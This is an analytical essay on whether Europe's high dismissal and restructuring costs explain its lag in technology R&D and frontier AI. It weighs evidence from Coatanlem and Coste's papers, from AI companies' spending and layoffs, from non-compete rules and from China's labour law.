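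The value of success matters as much as the cost of failure. The 2024 version used restructuring costs of 4 months in the United States and 24 in Europe, valued a successful business at one year's revenue instead of the four used in the 2025 example, and left out the initial investment. On those assumptions, five projects gained 60 in the United States and lost 140 in Europe, per 100 of revenue. With the lower valuation, the projects in the 2025 example would lose money in both places (76 million in the United States). If a success were worth 2 billion, the break-even failure rate would be 95% or higher in both places. High layoff costs are therefore decisive mainly for projects that would be only modestly profitable in the United States.

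Silicon Continent offers a version with much smaller layoff costs. An investment of $15 million has a one-in-five chance of earning $100 million, and failure costs $1 million in layoffs in California and $10 million in Germany. The Californian company expects to gain $4.2 million and the German one to lose $3 million. The higher layoff costs make the German project unprofitable because its expected gain was small even in California. Many projects may be like this, but the example doesn't show how many.

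### Restructuring costs and R&D across countries

When Coatanlem and Coste plot restructuring costs against technology and biotech R&D as a share of GDP, the countries lie close to a curve that accounts for 93% of the variation between them (R² = 0.93). Murphy and colleagues found a much weaker link between the OECD's strictness scores and patenting.

Without the doubtful figures for Denmark and Switzerland, the rounded numbers for the other seven countries with published R&D figures fit just as well. But like the earlier comparisons, this one covers only a few countries, and they differ in many ways besides layoff costs.

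Britain's restructuring costs are lower than Germany's, at 18 months against 31, but its R&D share is the same 0.6%. A curve through the paper's rounded figures would put Britain's share at about 0.9%. If cheaper layoffs were enough to raise technology investment, Britain should be well ahead of Germany.

The choice of industries also strengthens the result. The 2024 paper defined technology as information and communications. In 2025 the definition also included pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, which account for most of the Danish and Swiss totals. Including them is reasonable because drug development is risky. But Roche dates from 1896 and Novo Nordisk's predecessor from 1923, and neither is evidence that cheap layoffs produce software or chip companies. The 2024 paper lists Europe's three technology leaders as Nokia, SAP and Ericsson, which are based in Finland, Germany and Sweden.

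R&D figures are grouped by the company's nationality, so research that Roche and Novartis do in America counts as Swiss. Some classifications are judgment calls, such as counting the chipmaker STMicroelectronics as Italian and Spotify as Swedish, although official data list them elsewhere.

They also use South Korea and Taiwan, where technology and biotech R&D reaches 1.9% and 3.4% of GDP, to argue that a company can succeed without a large home market. This counts against the idea that Europe's fragmented market is the main obstacle. But South Korea is an awkward example for their theory, because its law allows layoffs for economic reasons only for urgent business necessity. The paper also gives no restructuring cost for the country.

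On their boldest assumption, that the whole relationship is causal, cutting restructuring costs from more than 30 months to about 3 would raise technology and biotech R&D in Germany, France and Italy from 0.5% to 2% of GDP, compared with 1.6% in the United States. Across the EU, the increase would be about €300 billion a year.

### Did Danish R&D jump because dismissal became easier?

A change within one country would be better evidence than a comparison between countries, and the paper offers Denmark as an example. Private R&D there rose by 125% over eight years from about 1995, compared with 60% in the United States and 40% in Germany. Biotech and pharmaceutical R&D seems to have risen even faster. The paper attributes this to flexicurity, which it dates to the labour-market programmes that began in 1994 and a social policy law of 1998.

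Denmark's 1994 programmes aimed to retrain unemployed people and get them back to work, and the 1998 law dealt with social assistance. Neither made dismissal easier. Danish employers' freedom to dismiss is usually traced to an 1899 agreement between unions and employers. If dismissal rules stayed much the same in 1994, they can't explain why R&D took off in 1995. At most, the Danish case would suggest that better support for the unemployed encourages investment, not that easier dismissal does.

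According to the paper, Finland's private R&D grew as fast as Denmark's over the same years, even though Finland had moderately strict dismissal rules and no comparable reform. However, Finland had Nokia, which was becoming the world's largest maker of mobile phones. Denmark was also recovering from a severe slump, with unemployment falling from about 12.5% in 1993 to 5.7% in 1999.

The paper's other case is Australia, which tightened its dismissal law in 2009. R&D there fell from 2.24% of GDP in 2008 to less than 1.7% in 2022. Here the law did change in the relevant way, but the fall took 14 years, and Australia's mining boom ended during that time. The paper also does not compare Australia with similar countries that kept their laws the same. The Danish and Australian cases are much weaker evidence than the studies of American states.

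### A simulation of company profits

Coatanlem and Coste also ask how German layoff costs would affect the profits of real companies. They collected the yearly revenues of about 4,200 firms from 2004 to 2023 and found that revenue volatility was 29% in pharmaceuticals and biotech, 22% in software and 19% in technology hardware, but below 15% in cars and chemicals.

They then ran a simulation on about 770 of these firms, nearly all of them American. Each firm starts with a profit margin of 10%. If its revenue falls by more than a tenth in a year, it cuts staff in proportion, minus the 5% who leave anyway. Technology firms also replace 3% of their staff in all other years, to bring in new skills. For example, a software firm that loses a quarter of its revenue has to dismiss a fifth of its staff. This costs about 17% of a year's revenue at German prices and about 4% at American ones.

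| Industry | Profit margin with German layoff costs | Profit margin with US layoff costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals and biotech | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| Technology hardware | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| Software | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| Cars | 9.0% | 9.8% |

The simulations show convincingly that the same layoff costs would hurt a volatile industry more than a stable one, as Saint-Paul's and Bartelsman and colleagues' models also imply. The estimated costs depend heavily on the assumptions. One assumption is that a software firm replaces 3% of its staff each year, which costs it about 2.5% of revenue in Germany and 0.6% in the United States. This accounts for up to 2 points of the 2.8-point gap between the two countries. The pharmaceutical result doesn't depend on this assumption, because that simulation includes only layoffs that follow a fall in revenue.

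The simulation also assumes that a firm in Germany would dismiss as many people as the same firm in America, and as quickly. A real German firm would probably dismiss fewer and wait for others to leave, which costs less than the simulated layoffs but leaves it with people it doesn't need. The simulation also holds wages fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility, raised by Lazear, that workers accept lower pay in return for security.

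The simulation isolates an effect on profits that follows from its assumptions. It can't show whether companies respond by investing less, although the paper claims a "strong causal relationship" on the grounds that it isolated a single factor.

Actual profits differ far more than the simulated ones. American software companies earned profits of 23% of revenue in 2023, and German ones 2%. The paper attributes the rest of the gap to growth. In years when their revenue rises, American software firms grow by 20% on average and German ones by 10%. In software, the largest firm tends to take most of the profit. The paper compares German companies to racing cars with poor brakes, whose drivers hesitate to accelerate. This explanation is plausible, but slower growth could just as easily come from smaller home markets or less capital.

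### Returns on venture capital

Saint-Paul's point was that large companies in countries with strict rules pay less for risky start-ups, and the 2024 paper also estimates how much this could reduce venture funds' returns. A fund typically backs ten companies and earns its return from one, so its return depends heavily on the price it gets for that one. The paper estimates that if buyers deducted half of the potential restructuring cost, European funds would earn about four percentage points a year less than American ones.

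They then compared the returns of actual funds started between 1998 and 2022. The median American fund returned 9.43% a year and the median European fund 4.38%. The gap was also about five points at the upper quartile. They treat the match with their predicted four-point gap as confirmation.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if restructuring costs explained four of the five points, then smaller stock markets, less experienced investors and fragmented customers would together explain only one. The European Commission considers stock markets important because more than 80% of European flotations take place on domestic exchanges, which have fewer investors. The data also come from different providers, eFront Pevara for Europe and Cambridge Associates for the United States.

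Other figures show no consistent gap. Sifted's *European VCs outperform US VCs over 10 and 15 year horizons* (2024) reports data from Invest Europe, an industry body, in which European funds returned 20.77% a year over ten years and North American funds 18.18%. Over 15 years the two were almost equal. These returns cover particular periods and probably pool all funds, so a few huge successes can raise them while the typical fund does badly. The study that found a gap compares funds by starting year, which is reasonable, but the gap it found is between typical funds.

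The gap in venture returns also varies over time. British funds started between 2020 and 2023 were worth 1.22 times what investors had paid in, compared with 1.14 times for American funds, though earlier British funds lagged behind (Crowdfund Insider, *UK VC Market Compares Favorably to EU, US*, 2025). Young funds' values are mostly estimates, however, and the American lead may be returning. In 2025 the Cambridge Associates index of American venture funds returned 21.1% (Sample, Carneal and Slotsky, *US Private Equity & Venture Capital Benchmark Commentary*, 2026). The Cambridge Associates index for the rest of the world returned 13.1% in dollars but −0.3% in euros (Sample, Carneal and Slotsky, companion report, 2026). Dismissal laws barely changed over these years, so they can't explain why the gap varied, although they might still lower European returns throughout.

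A study by Ant Bozkaya and William Kerr, which Coatanlem and Coste cite, gives better support for an effect on start-ups and does not depend on measuring fund returns. It used records of several million European companies and found that strict labour regulation holds back venture investment in industries where firms often have to change their workforce.

### How much of the investment gap is left to explain?

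Critics mostly accept that layoffs are expensive in Europe but dispute how much this explains. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC 2025) blames chronic underinvestment and strict limits on public spending for Europe's productivity gap with the United States. Kleinknecht (2026) goes further and argues that the labour market rigidities that governments removed had been useful for innovation, especially where knowledge builds up over many years. This is close to Hall and Soskice's account of German engineering, but it is a weaker objection here because the gap is in software rather than engineering.

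Pietro Galeone works at the Bocconi University institute that published both papers, and Coatanlem and Coste thank him for questions that led them to collect the company data. In *For a Labor Day Against the Threat of Social Competitiveness*, Galeone (2026) still sees "no reliable evidence" of how far labour rights hamper innovation, and would strengthen capital markets and simplify bureaucracy first. He does not discuss their findings. His statement is too strong given the studies of firms and law changes, but he is right that little is known about the size of the effect.

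In interviews for the European Investment Bank, founders who left Europe mostly gave access to markets and funding as their reasons, according to Science Business' *Targeted tax incentives and labour reform*, although the study also suggested labour reform. Founders of small companies would not usually have paid large restructuring costs themselves, so their answers are little evidence of what potential buyers of their companies think.

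Coatanlem and Coste make a good case against blaming Europe's weak technology investment on a general lack of capital, a single market or an entrepreneurial culture. These weaknesses should also hurt carmakers and aircraft makers, yet Europe invests as much as America outside technology. They add that investors go wherever returns are high, so a shortage of funding is a result of low profits. Their case isn't conclusive, because software depends more than car manufacturing on quickly reaching a huge number of customers, and new companies depend more than old ones on outside funding.

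The economists Gilbert Cette and Jimmy Lopez, whose work the 2024 paper cites, independently estimated that American-style dismissal rules would raise R&D capital per worker by more than 30% in Germany and more than 50% in France. But if European technology R&D rose by half from its 2022 level, from €54 billion to €81 billion, it would close only about a ninth of the gap with the United States, where the figure is €300 billion. Technology might respond more strongly than other industries, but it would have to respond many times more strongly for restructuring costs to be the main explanation.

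Economists sympathetic to the argument are cautious about it. Schoefer's *Eurosclerosis at 40* (2025) suggests only that rigid labour markets might contribute to Europe's weakness in technology, alongside fragmented capital and product markets. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schoefer (2025) call flexibility an important source of growth when technology is changing fast, but ask for more research on the size of the effect.

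Better data would have to come from companies, but Coatanlem and Coste report that every company and consulting firm they asked refused to share figures in writing. French tax records didn't help either. In May 2025 the European Commission announced a study of restructuring based on company data, to begin in 2026. Coatanlem and Coste want any such survey to separate the best-paid tenth of employees from the rest, because their argument depends most on the cost of dismissing engineers and researchers, and no public figures cover them separately.

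## How would job protection affect a company that builds frontier AI?

Two kinds of company build frontier AI. Google and Meta are large incumbents with tens of thousands of people in other businesses, and they have to move staff and money into AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral began as AI companies. At least half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending goes on compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models.

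European dismissal rules would slow an established company's move into AI. They would do less direct harm to a specialist AI developer because, even in Germany, layoffs would cost it little compared with what it spends on compute.

### Moving a large company into AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. Around that time, three of the largest American technology companies cut 43,000 jobs in just over four months. The dates and numbers come from Coatanlem and Coste.

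| Company | Announced | Jobs cut | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 9 November 2022 | 11,000 | not stated |
| Microsoft | 18 January 2023 | 10,000 (5% of staff) | finished by the end of March |
| Google | 20 January 2023 | 12,000 (6% of staff) | US staff learned by email the same day |
| Meta | 14 March 2023 | 10,000 | mostly finished by May |

Meta's two rounds of layoffs removed about a quarter of its workforce. It then hired around 10,000 engineers and increased its spending on AI chips, which Coatanlem and Coste put at about $1 billion in 2022, $20 billion in 2023 and $37 billion in 2024. The 2023 figure is probably too high, since it rests on 350,000 chips that Meta did not plan to own until the end of 2024, but spending clearly rose.

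Meta's first round of layoffs came three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so it can't have been a reaction to ChatGPT, although Coatanlem and Coste present the industry's layoffs that way. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, blamed the round on hiring too many people during the pandemic. Still, cheap dismissal let these companies correct their overhiring quickly, just as a new use for the money appeared.

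Google's layoffs cost $2.1 billion. Layoffs cost an average of 31 months of pay per worker in Germany and 7 in the United States, and scaling up by that ratio gives a German cost of about $9.3 billion. The extra $7.2 billion would have been about a tenth of the profit that Google's parent company made in 2023. Google could have paid it, but a less profitable company might not have gone ahead with the layoffs.

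In January 2024 SAP, Germany's largest software company, announced a similar plan to restructure about 8,000 jobs to concentrate on AI, and it later raised the number to between 9,000 and 10,000. It cut 3,479 jobs in Germany, where 2,800 people volunteered for early retirement and 600 took a voluntary leave scheme. The worldwide payouts come to about €3.2 billion, or roughly €340,000 per job, compared with an operating profit of €4.7 billion in 2024. The programme took about a year and a half, while Microsoft's took ten weeks.

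So a European incumbent can make this kind of move, but it pays more, waits longer and has less control over who leaves. Voluntary departure schemes attract people who are near retirement or can easily find another job, who aren't necessarily the ones whose skills the company no longer needs.

### Hiring again after layoffs

An established company that changes direction wants to hire soon after it dismisses people. In July 2024 the American software company Intuit announced that it would lay off about 1,800 people, a tenth of its staff, and hire 1,800 others, mostly in engineering, product and customer-facing jobs. American federal law has no general rule against this. Many European countries, including France, give dismissed employees priority for suitable vacancies, under conditions that vary. Coatanlem and Coste list how long this priority lasts.

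| Country | How long the claim can last |
|---|---|
| Poland | 15 months |
| France, Luxembourg, Norway | 1 year |
| Germany | up to 7 months |
| Italy, Finland, Netherlands | about 6 months |

German courts generally recognise a right to return only if a suitable job opens up before the employee's notice period ends. That period is seven months for someone with 20 years' service, but shorter for most employees.

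How much the rules matter for AI depends on which jobs count as suitable. Coatanlem and Coste worry that a regulator might treat virtual-reality engineers and AI engineers as having similar skills. Someone dismissed from a virtual-reality team would have a weak claim to a job training large models, because few people can do that work, but a strong claim to one of the many ordinary software engineering jobs that incumbents fill for AI products.

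The hiring freezes that companies impose to avoid lawsuits may do more harm than the job protection rules. According to Coatanlem and Coste, these freezes often last more than two years in total. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so a company that froze hiring for two years would miss several generations of models.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

American technology companies have continued to cut jobs while spending more on AI. Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs between May and July 2025. In January 2026 Meta cut about 1,500 from Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, and moved investment towards AI glasses and other wearable devices.

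They have also cut jobs within AI. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 people who labelled training data, Business Insider reported. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, its AI division, while still hiring for the small team that builds its most advanced models. It told the affected American staff on the day it announced the cuts. In France, consultation and official approval could have taken months.

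Meta's layoffs allow a comparison between countries within one company. In February 2025, it dismissed about 5% of its staff, choosing those it rated as the weakest performers. Reuters reported that it exempted employees in Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands because of local regulations. Meta seems to have announced the French part of its 2022 layoffs only in January 2024, more than 13 months after the American part. In 2023, Amazon offered French employees a year's salary to leave voluntarily, according to Works in Progress.

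A European office of an American company can therefore be slower and more expensive to shrink. This gives the company a reason to put its least certain projects elsewhere, although none of these cases shows that a company did so.

A failed AI project can lose more money than severance would cost. General Motors bought the robotaxi company Cruise in 2016 and stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. Works in Progress reports that Cruise lost $3.4 billion in 2023 on $102 million of rides. GM dismissed about 1,000 Cruise employees in early 2025. If they earned an average of $250,000 a year, which is a guess, dismissing them at the German rate would have cost about $650 million, a fifth of Cruise's 2023 loss.

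### What frontier developers spend their money on

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in 2026 because it was preparing to list on the stock market. Its operating expenses for July to September were $17.5 billion, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $9.9 billion of that, or 56%, according to Sacra's profile, *Anthropic*.

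Pay took $1.7 billion, or about 10%. That still comes to about $107,000 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year (Kabir, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, 2026). Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). Matching its employees' charitable donations added $2.0 billion in non-cash charges.

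OpenAI's figures are older and less complete. It spent $34 billion in 2025, including $17.2 billion paid to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing that year, according to audited accounts cited in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). In March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Tetley (2026).

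The effect of a layoff on a company's budget depends on three numbers:

layoff bill as a share of a year's spending = share of staff dismissed × pay as a share of spending × months of pay per person ÷ 12

The table assumes that each company dismisses a tenth of its staff, whose average pay matches the company's. It uses average restructuring costs of 7 months of pay in the United States, 31 in Germany and 38 in France. It estimates Anthropic's annual spending at about $70 billion by treating the third quarter of 2026 as typical of a full year. OpenAI's pay bill is an assumption based on Anthropic's pay per person. The last row is Coatanlem and Coste's hypothetical software company.

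| Company | Pay as a share of spending | Bill at US cost | Bill at German cost | Bill at French cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| Hypothetical software company | 40% | 2.3% | 10.3% | 12.7% |

German rules would add about 2%, or around $1.4 billion, to Anthropic's spending for the year, and 8% to the software company's. OpenAI's true figure is probably lower than the one in the table, because the calculation uses its 2026 headcount with its 2025 spending, and its spending has risen since. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company is on track to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it takes in.

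Even these percentages are probably too high, because much of the pay at frontier developers comes as shares. Anthropic's pay bill for the first half of 2026 was about $2.6 billion higher than a year earlier, and shares made up $1.9 billion of the increase. Cash was at most about a third of the total pay bill. European severance is usually based on salary and bonus, so the German severance bill for Anthropic would fall from 2.5% of spending to less than 1%.

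Frontier developers have few long-serving employees, whereas the German and French averages include many workers close to retirement. Most of Anthropic's staff joined in the past two years. In France, a court can normally award someone with three years' service no more than four months' pay for an unjustified dismissal, so that employee has little power to bargain for 38 months' pay.

Mistral is the most relevant case, because it is the only one of the three headquartered in a country with strict rules. In September 2026 it announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Its staff and spending are less well documented than Anthropic's, so these numbers are only illustrative. If it employed 1,000 people on an average of €100,000 and dismissed 100 of them, it would pay about €32 million at the French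 average, against €6 million at the American average. If it spent €1 billion a year, the difference would add 2.6% to its costs.

### Compute commitments are the larger risk

A frontier developer that fails would owe far more for compute than for severance. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, total about $895 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Sacra. Dismissing every Anthropic employee at the German average, with shares included, would cost about $17.6 billion, a quarter of that year's payments.

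OpenAI's plans are on the same scale. In a July 2026 presentation to investors, it projected a compute bill of $856 billion, up from $600 billion in February, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

A developer could resell some of the computing capacity it no longer wanted, but it couldn't recover severance. However, the most likely reason for a frontier developer to fail is a fall in demand for AI, and many companies would then be trying to sell capacity at once.

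Anthropic already pays extra for flexible computing. It blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on the donation matching and $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which it said costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. Saint-Paul's argument about dismissal costs applies here, since a long commitment is cheap if the product lasts and expensive if it doesn't. But these companies' long commitments are to data centres, and those are as binding in California as in Paris.

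Fast growth also limits the effect of job protection on frontier developers. If one of Anthropic's projects had failed in 2025, the company could have moved the team to another project, as German law would have required. Strict rules would start to matter if a frontier developer had to shrink, or if a new method made most of its researchers' skills obsolete.

### Acquisitions, venture returns and recruitment

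Job protection could also affect AI start-ups that never dismiss anyone. Buyers might offer them lower prices, as Saint-Paul expected, and people might be reluctant to leave secure jobs to join them.

Works in Progress reports that 79% of the start-up acquisitions recorded by the database Crunchbase between 2012 and 2016 took place in the United States. American companies bought 44% of the European start-ups sold. These figures fit the argument that European companies are reluctant buyers, but don't test it. Crunchbase is an American company and may cover its home market better, and the richest technology companies are American for several reasons.

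Some large technology companies have hired the people they wanted from an AI start-up without taking over its whole workforce. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection and paid for a licence to its technology instead of buying the company. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August, hiring its founders. When a business changes hands in the European Union, its employees move to the new owner with their existing contracts, and the sale itself is not a valid reason to dismiss them. In work that depends mainly on people, hiring most of a team can count as a transfer of the business, so a deal like Microsoft's might still fall under this rule.

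Dismissal costs would probably lower the price of some start-ups far more than others. At the average French dismissal cost, dismissing all 1,000 of the imagined Mistral employees would cost about €317 million, or 1.5% of the company's valuation. If a buyer deducted half of that, as Coatanlem and Coste assume, the price would fall by only about 0.75%. For a start-up with 200 staff on €80,000 each and a valuation of €50 million, dismissing everyone would cost slightly more than the company is worth, so deducting half would halve the price. Dismissal costs therefore reduce venture returns mainly on start-ups with many employees and a modest price. They have little effect on the chance of a huge success, which attracts investors to frontier AI. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) shows that investors from outside Europe are willing to back a French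 company despite French labour law.

The effect on recruitment is harder to measure. An engineer who has spent 15 years at a German carmaker gives up a good deal of protection by moving to a start-up. She would have no general protection from dismissal for her first six months, and after that her short service would count against her in the social selection for layoffs. The start-up has to pay her more to make up for this. An American lab offering a million dollars a year could easily do that, but a small European company might find it difficult.

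Employers may also hire more cautiously. According to Works in Progress, 0.1% of employees in Germany are fired in a given month, compared with 1% in the United States. A company that expects to keep nearly everyone would find it risky to grow its staff more than fivefold in under two years, as Anthropic did. The six-month qualifying period reduces this risk by giving the employer time to discover a poor hire, but it doesn't help when a good engineer's project ends in their third year.

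Some founders move their companies abroad. Works in Progress gives the example of Bird, a Dutch messaging company whose employees complained in 2024 that it had long been large enough to need a works council. The magazine says the founder moved the company abroad to avoid setting one up. The founder himself blamed European regulation and said the region lacked what a company needs to innovate in AI. Because several complaints were involved, this case is weak evidence about the effect of any one of them.

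### Rules on leaving a job

Rules on what employees can do after leaving a job may matter more to frontier AI than dismissal law. The main rules cover non-compete clauses, which stop a departing employee from joining a rival for a set time.

California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses for ordinary employees since 1872, and since 2024 this has included clauses signed in other states. The other American states also have at-will employment, or something close to it, but most allow non-compete clauses to some extent. Silicon Valley companies can therefore dismiss employees at will and hire them from competitors, but research on at-will employment does not cover the effects of employees' freedom to join competitors.

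Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and an enforceable one-year non-compete clause would have at least delayed them. Researchers' movement between AI companies has not slowed since. Kabir reports that a researcher Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after only a year.

British employers can dismiss people fairly easily by European standards, and British courts enforce non-compete clauses that they consider reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was using non-competes of six months or a year for some of its staff in Britain, and paying them during that time. Google said that it used such clauses selectively. Even if she is paid, a researcher who spends a year away from the newest models loses much of what makes her valuable to another lab.

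Continental European countries mostly allow non-compete clauses but make employers pay for them. In Germany, an employer must pay at least half of the employee's former salary for as long as the restriction lasts, up to two years. French courts also require compensation. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, so these rules do not prevent researchers in France from leaving to start a rival.

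There is good evidence that non-compete clauses keep people in their jobs. Michigan began to allow them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it replaced an older law that banned them. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared inventors there with those in states that kept their bans, and found that Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers. The fall was about twice as large for inventors with narrow technical specialities. Hawaii banned the clauses for technology workers in 2015, and Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that job changes rose by 11% and the pay of new recruits by 4%.

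Noncompete clauses could in theory either help or hurt innovation. Companies might invest less in research if their staff can take the results to a rival, but staff who move also carry knowledge to places that can use it, as Hall and Soskice described in the American system. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei found that when American states made the clauses easier to enforce, patenting (weighted by citations) fell by 16% to 19% over the following decade, a larger effect than most estimates for dismissal law. AI developers rely more on unpatented know-how than the companies in these studies did, so movement between employers is probably even more important to them.

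The US Federal Trade Commission banned nearly all non-compete clauses in April 2024, but a Texas court struck the ban down that August and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. That year, Florida allowed restrictions of up to four years for some well-paid staff. In Britain, the government promised in 2023 to limit the clauses to three months but did not legislate. The next government published options in November 2025, including a time limit, a ban below a certain salary and a complete ban. A ban that covered only lower-paid workers would not help AI researchers.

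### Which AI companies dismissal costs affect most

Dismissal costs matter most to an established company with a large payroll, modest profits and many people whose skills don't suit AI. SAP is closer to this description than Google is. Dismissal costs matter second most to companies that build products on other people's models and employ many engineers and salespeople to sell and install them, because these companies' costs resemble those of the hypothetical software company. They matter least to specialist frontier developers, though they are starting to matter more to OpenAI as it adds thousands of people.

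Specialist AI companies still depend on large technology companies. More than 80% of American technology R&D takes place in companies with over 1,000 employees, according to Coatanlem and Coste. Microsoft provided much of OpenAI's money and computing in its early years, and Google is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of compute. If strict dismissal rules helped to prevent Europe from developing companies like these, they also deprived European AI start-ups of rich local backers. That effect would be much larger than Mistral's own severance costs, but it is disputed whether dismissal costs explain why Europe has so few technology giants.

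## Does the location of frontier AI developers fit the explanation?

The location of frontier AI developers only partly fits the explanation. The United States has the weakest job protection of any rich country and builds the most capable models, as the explanation predicts. But China, which ranks second, has strict dismissal laws on paper, and the European countries where layoffs cost least have no frontier developer.

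### Where the models come from

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI, counts notable AI models by country. It uses a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, which includes a model if it advanced the state of the art, was historically important or drew many citations. The table shows the 2025 counts beside the restructuring costs from Coatanlem and Coste.

| Country | Notable models, 2025 | Per 10 million people | Restructuring cost, months of pay |
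|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 1.5 | 7 |
| China | 30 | 0.2 | no estimate |
| South Korea | 5 | 1.0 | no estimate |
| Canada | 1 | 0.2 | no estimate |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0.1 | 18 |
| France | 1 | 0.1 | 38 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Sweden | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Denmark | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Switzerland | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The index's chart shows only selected places, but a second chart shows a total of two models for Europe, so the British and French models are the only European ones.

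Most notable models are not frontier models, so capability scores are a better guide to who leads. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, every model that led this index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

China came closer to the United States in 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third on the main index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), with 57 points against 60 for Anthropic's leading model. The gap then widened again. On a later version of the index, archived by the newsletter The Code, the best American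 models scored 53 and the best open Chinese models scored 44.

Money and computing power are more concentrated than models. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to the Stanford index (reported in The Next Web, 2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *Compute Forecast*, by Europe 2031, a project that writes scenarios about Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, down from 6–7%.

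### The United States and Canada

America as a whole fits the theory, but at-will employment cannot explain the pattern inside the country. California received $218 billion of the $285.9 billion, although every state except Montana has at-will employment. California also limits it more than many other states. Its courts recognise all three exceptions described earlier, including the good-faith exception, which Texas never adopted. Something else must explain why a lab would be built in San Francisco rather than Dallas, perhaps venture capital, universities or California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses.

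Canada is the closest thing to a control case. Its dismissal rules are among the loosest in the OECD, it shares a language and a border with the United States, and much of the early research on deep learning took place in Toronto and Montreal. But Canada produced one notable model in 2025, compared with the six it would have produced at the American rate per person.

Part of the reason is that American companies bought Canadian research. In 2013 Google paid $44 million for a three-person company that Geoffrey Hinton had set up with two of his University of Toronto students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. Cohere, a Toronto company that former Google researchers founded in 2019, sells models to businesses but does not compete for the top scores.

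### China

China's Labour Contract Law took effect in 2008, and on paper it resembles European law more than American. When the OECD last scored China, its rules for dismissing permanent staff came out stricter than those of most member countries. Besides the list of permitted reasons and severance of a month's pay per year of service, the main provisions are these:

- An employer must normally give 30 days' notice or a month's pay instead.
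- Severance doubles if the dismissal was unlawful, or the employee can ask for the job back instead.
- After two fixed-term contracts or ten years of service, an employee can generally demand a permanent contract.
- A company that dismisses 20 people or a tenth of its staff must explain the plan to the union or the workforce 30 days ahead and report it to the local labour bureau. It must give preference to people with long contracts or dependants, and if it hires again within six months, to those it dismissed.

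The law restricts an AI company much less than this list suggests. Unlike in France, a mass layoff does not need official approval, and the permitted reasons include a change of products and a major technological innovation. The law also caps severance for well-paid employees by not counting pay above three times the local average or years of service beyond twelve.

An engineer who earns ¥100,000 a month in a city where the average is ¥12,000, roughly Beijing's level, and has worked for the company for three years would receive severance of 3 × ¥36,000 = ¥108,000, or about one month of her pay. If the dismissal was unlawful, she would get a little over two months. Coatanlem and Coste report that American technology companies typically spend three to five months' pay per person on restructuring, so the Chinese legal minimum for a highly paid engineer with short service is lower than what these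 companies pay voluntarily. Many Chinese technology companies pay more than the minimum, but nobody has published an average comparable to those for Germany or France.

Enforcement is uneven. Disputes brought to labour arbitration almost doubled in the law's first year, from about 350,000 to 693,000. Mary Gallagher and colleagues compared surveys from 2005 and 2010 and found that more urban workers had written contracts after the law than before. But technology companies openly ran a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, for years before the Supreme People's Court declared it illegal in 2021.

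Arbitrators sometimes protect people whose skills have become obsolete. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company dismissed a manual map-data collector after automating his work. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own decision, not an unforeseeable change in its circumstances. A ruling like this raises the cost of replacing staff after a successful innovation, which is the central cost in Griffith and Macartney's model.

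Even so, large Chinese companies have shrunk quickly. Alibaba's filings show that its workforce fell from about 255,000 in March 2022 to 205,000 two years later, before it sold its main retail chains. In 2025 it released 11 notable models, more than any organisation except OpenAI and Google. Like Meta, Alibaba cut staff and then spent heavily on AI, but it did so under a law that is much stricter on paper.

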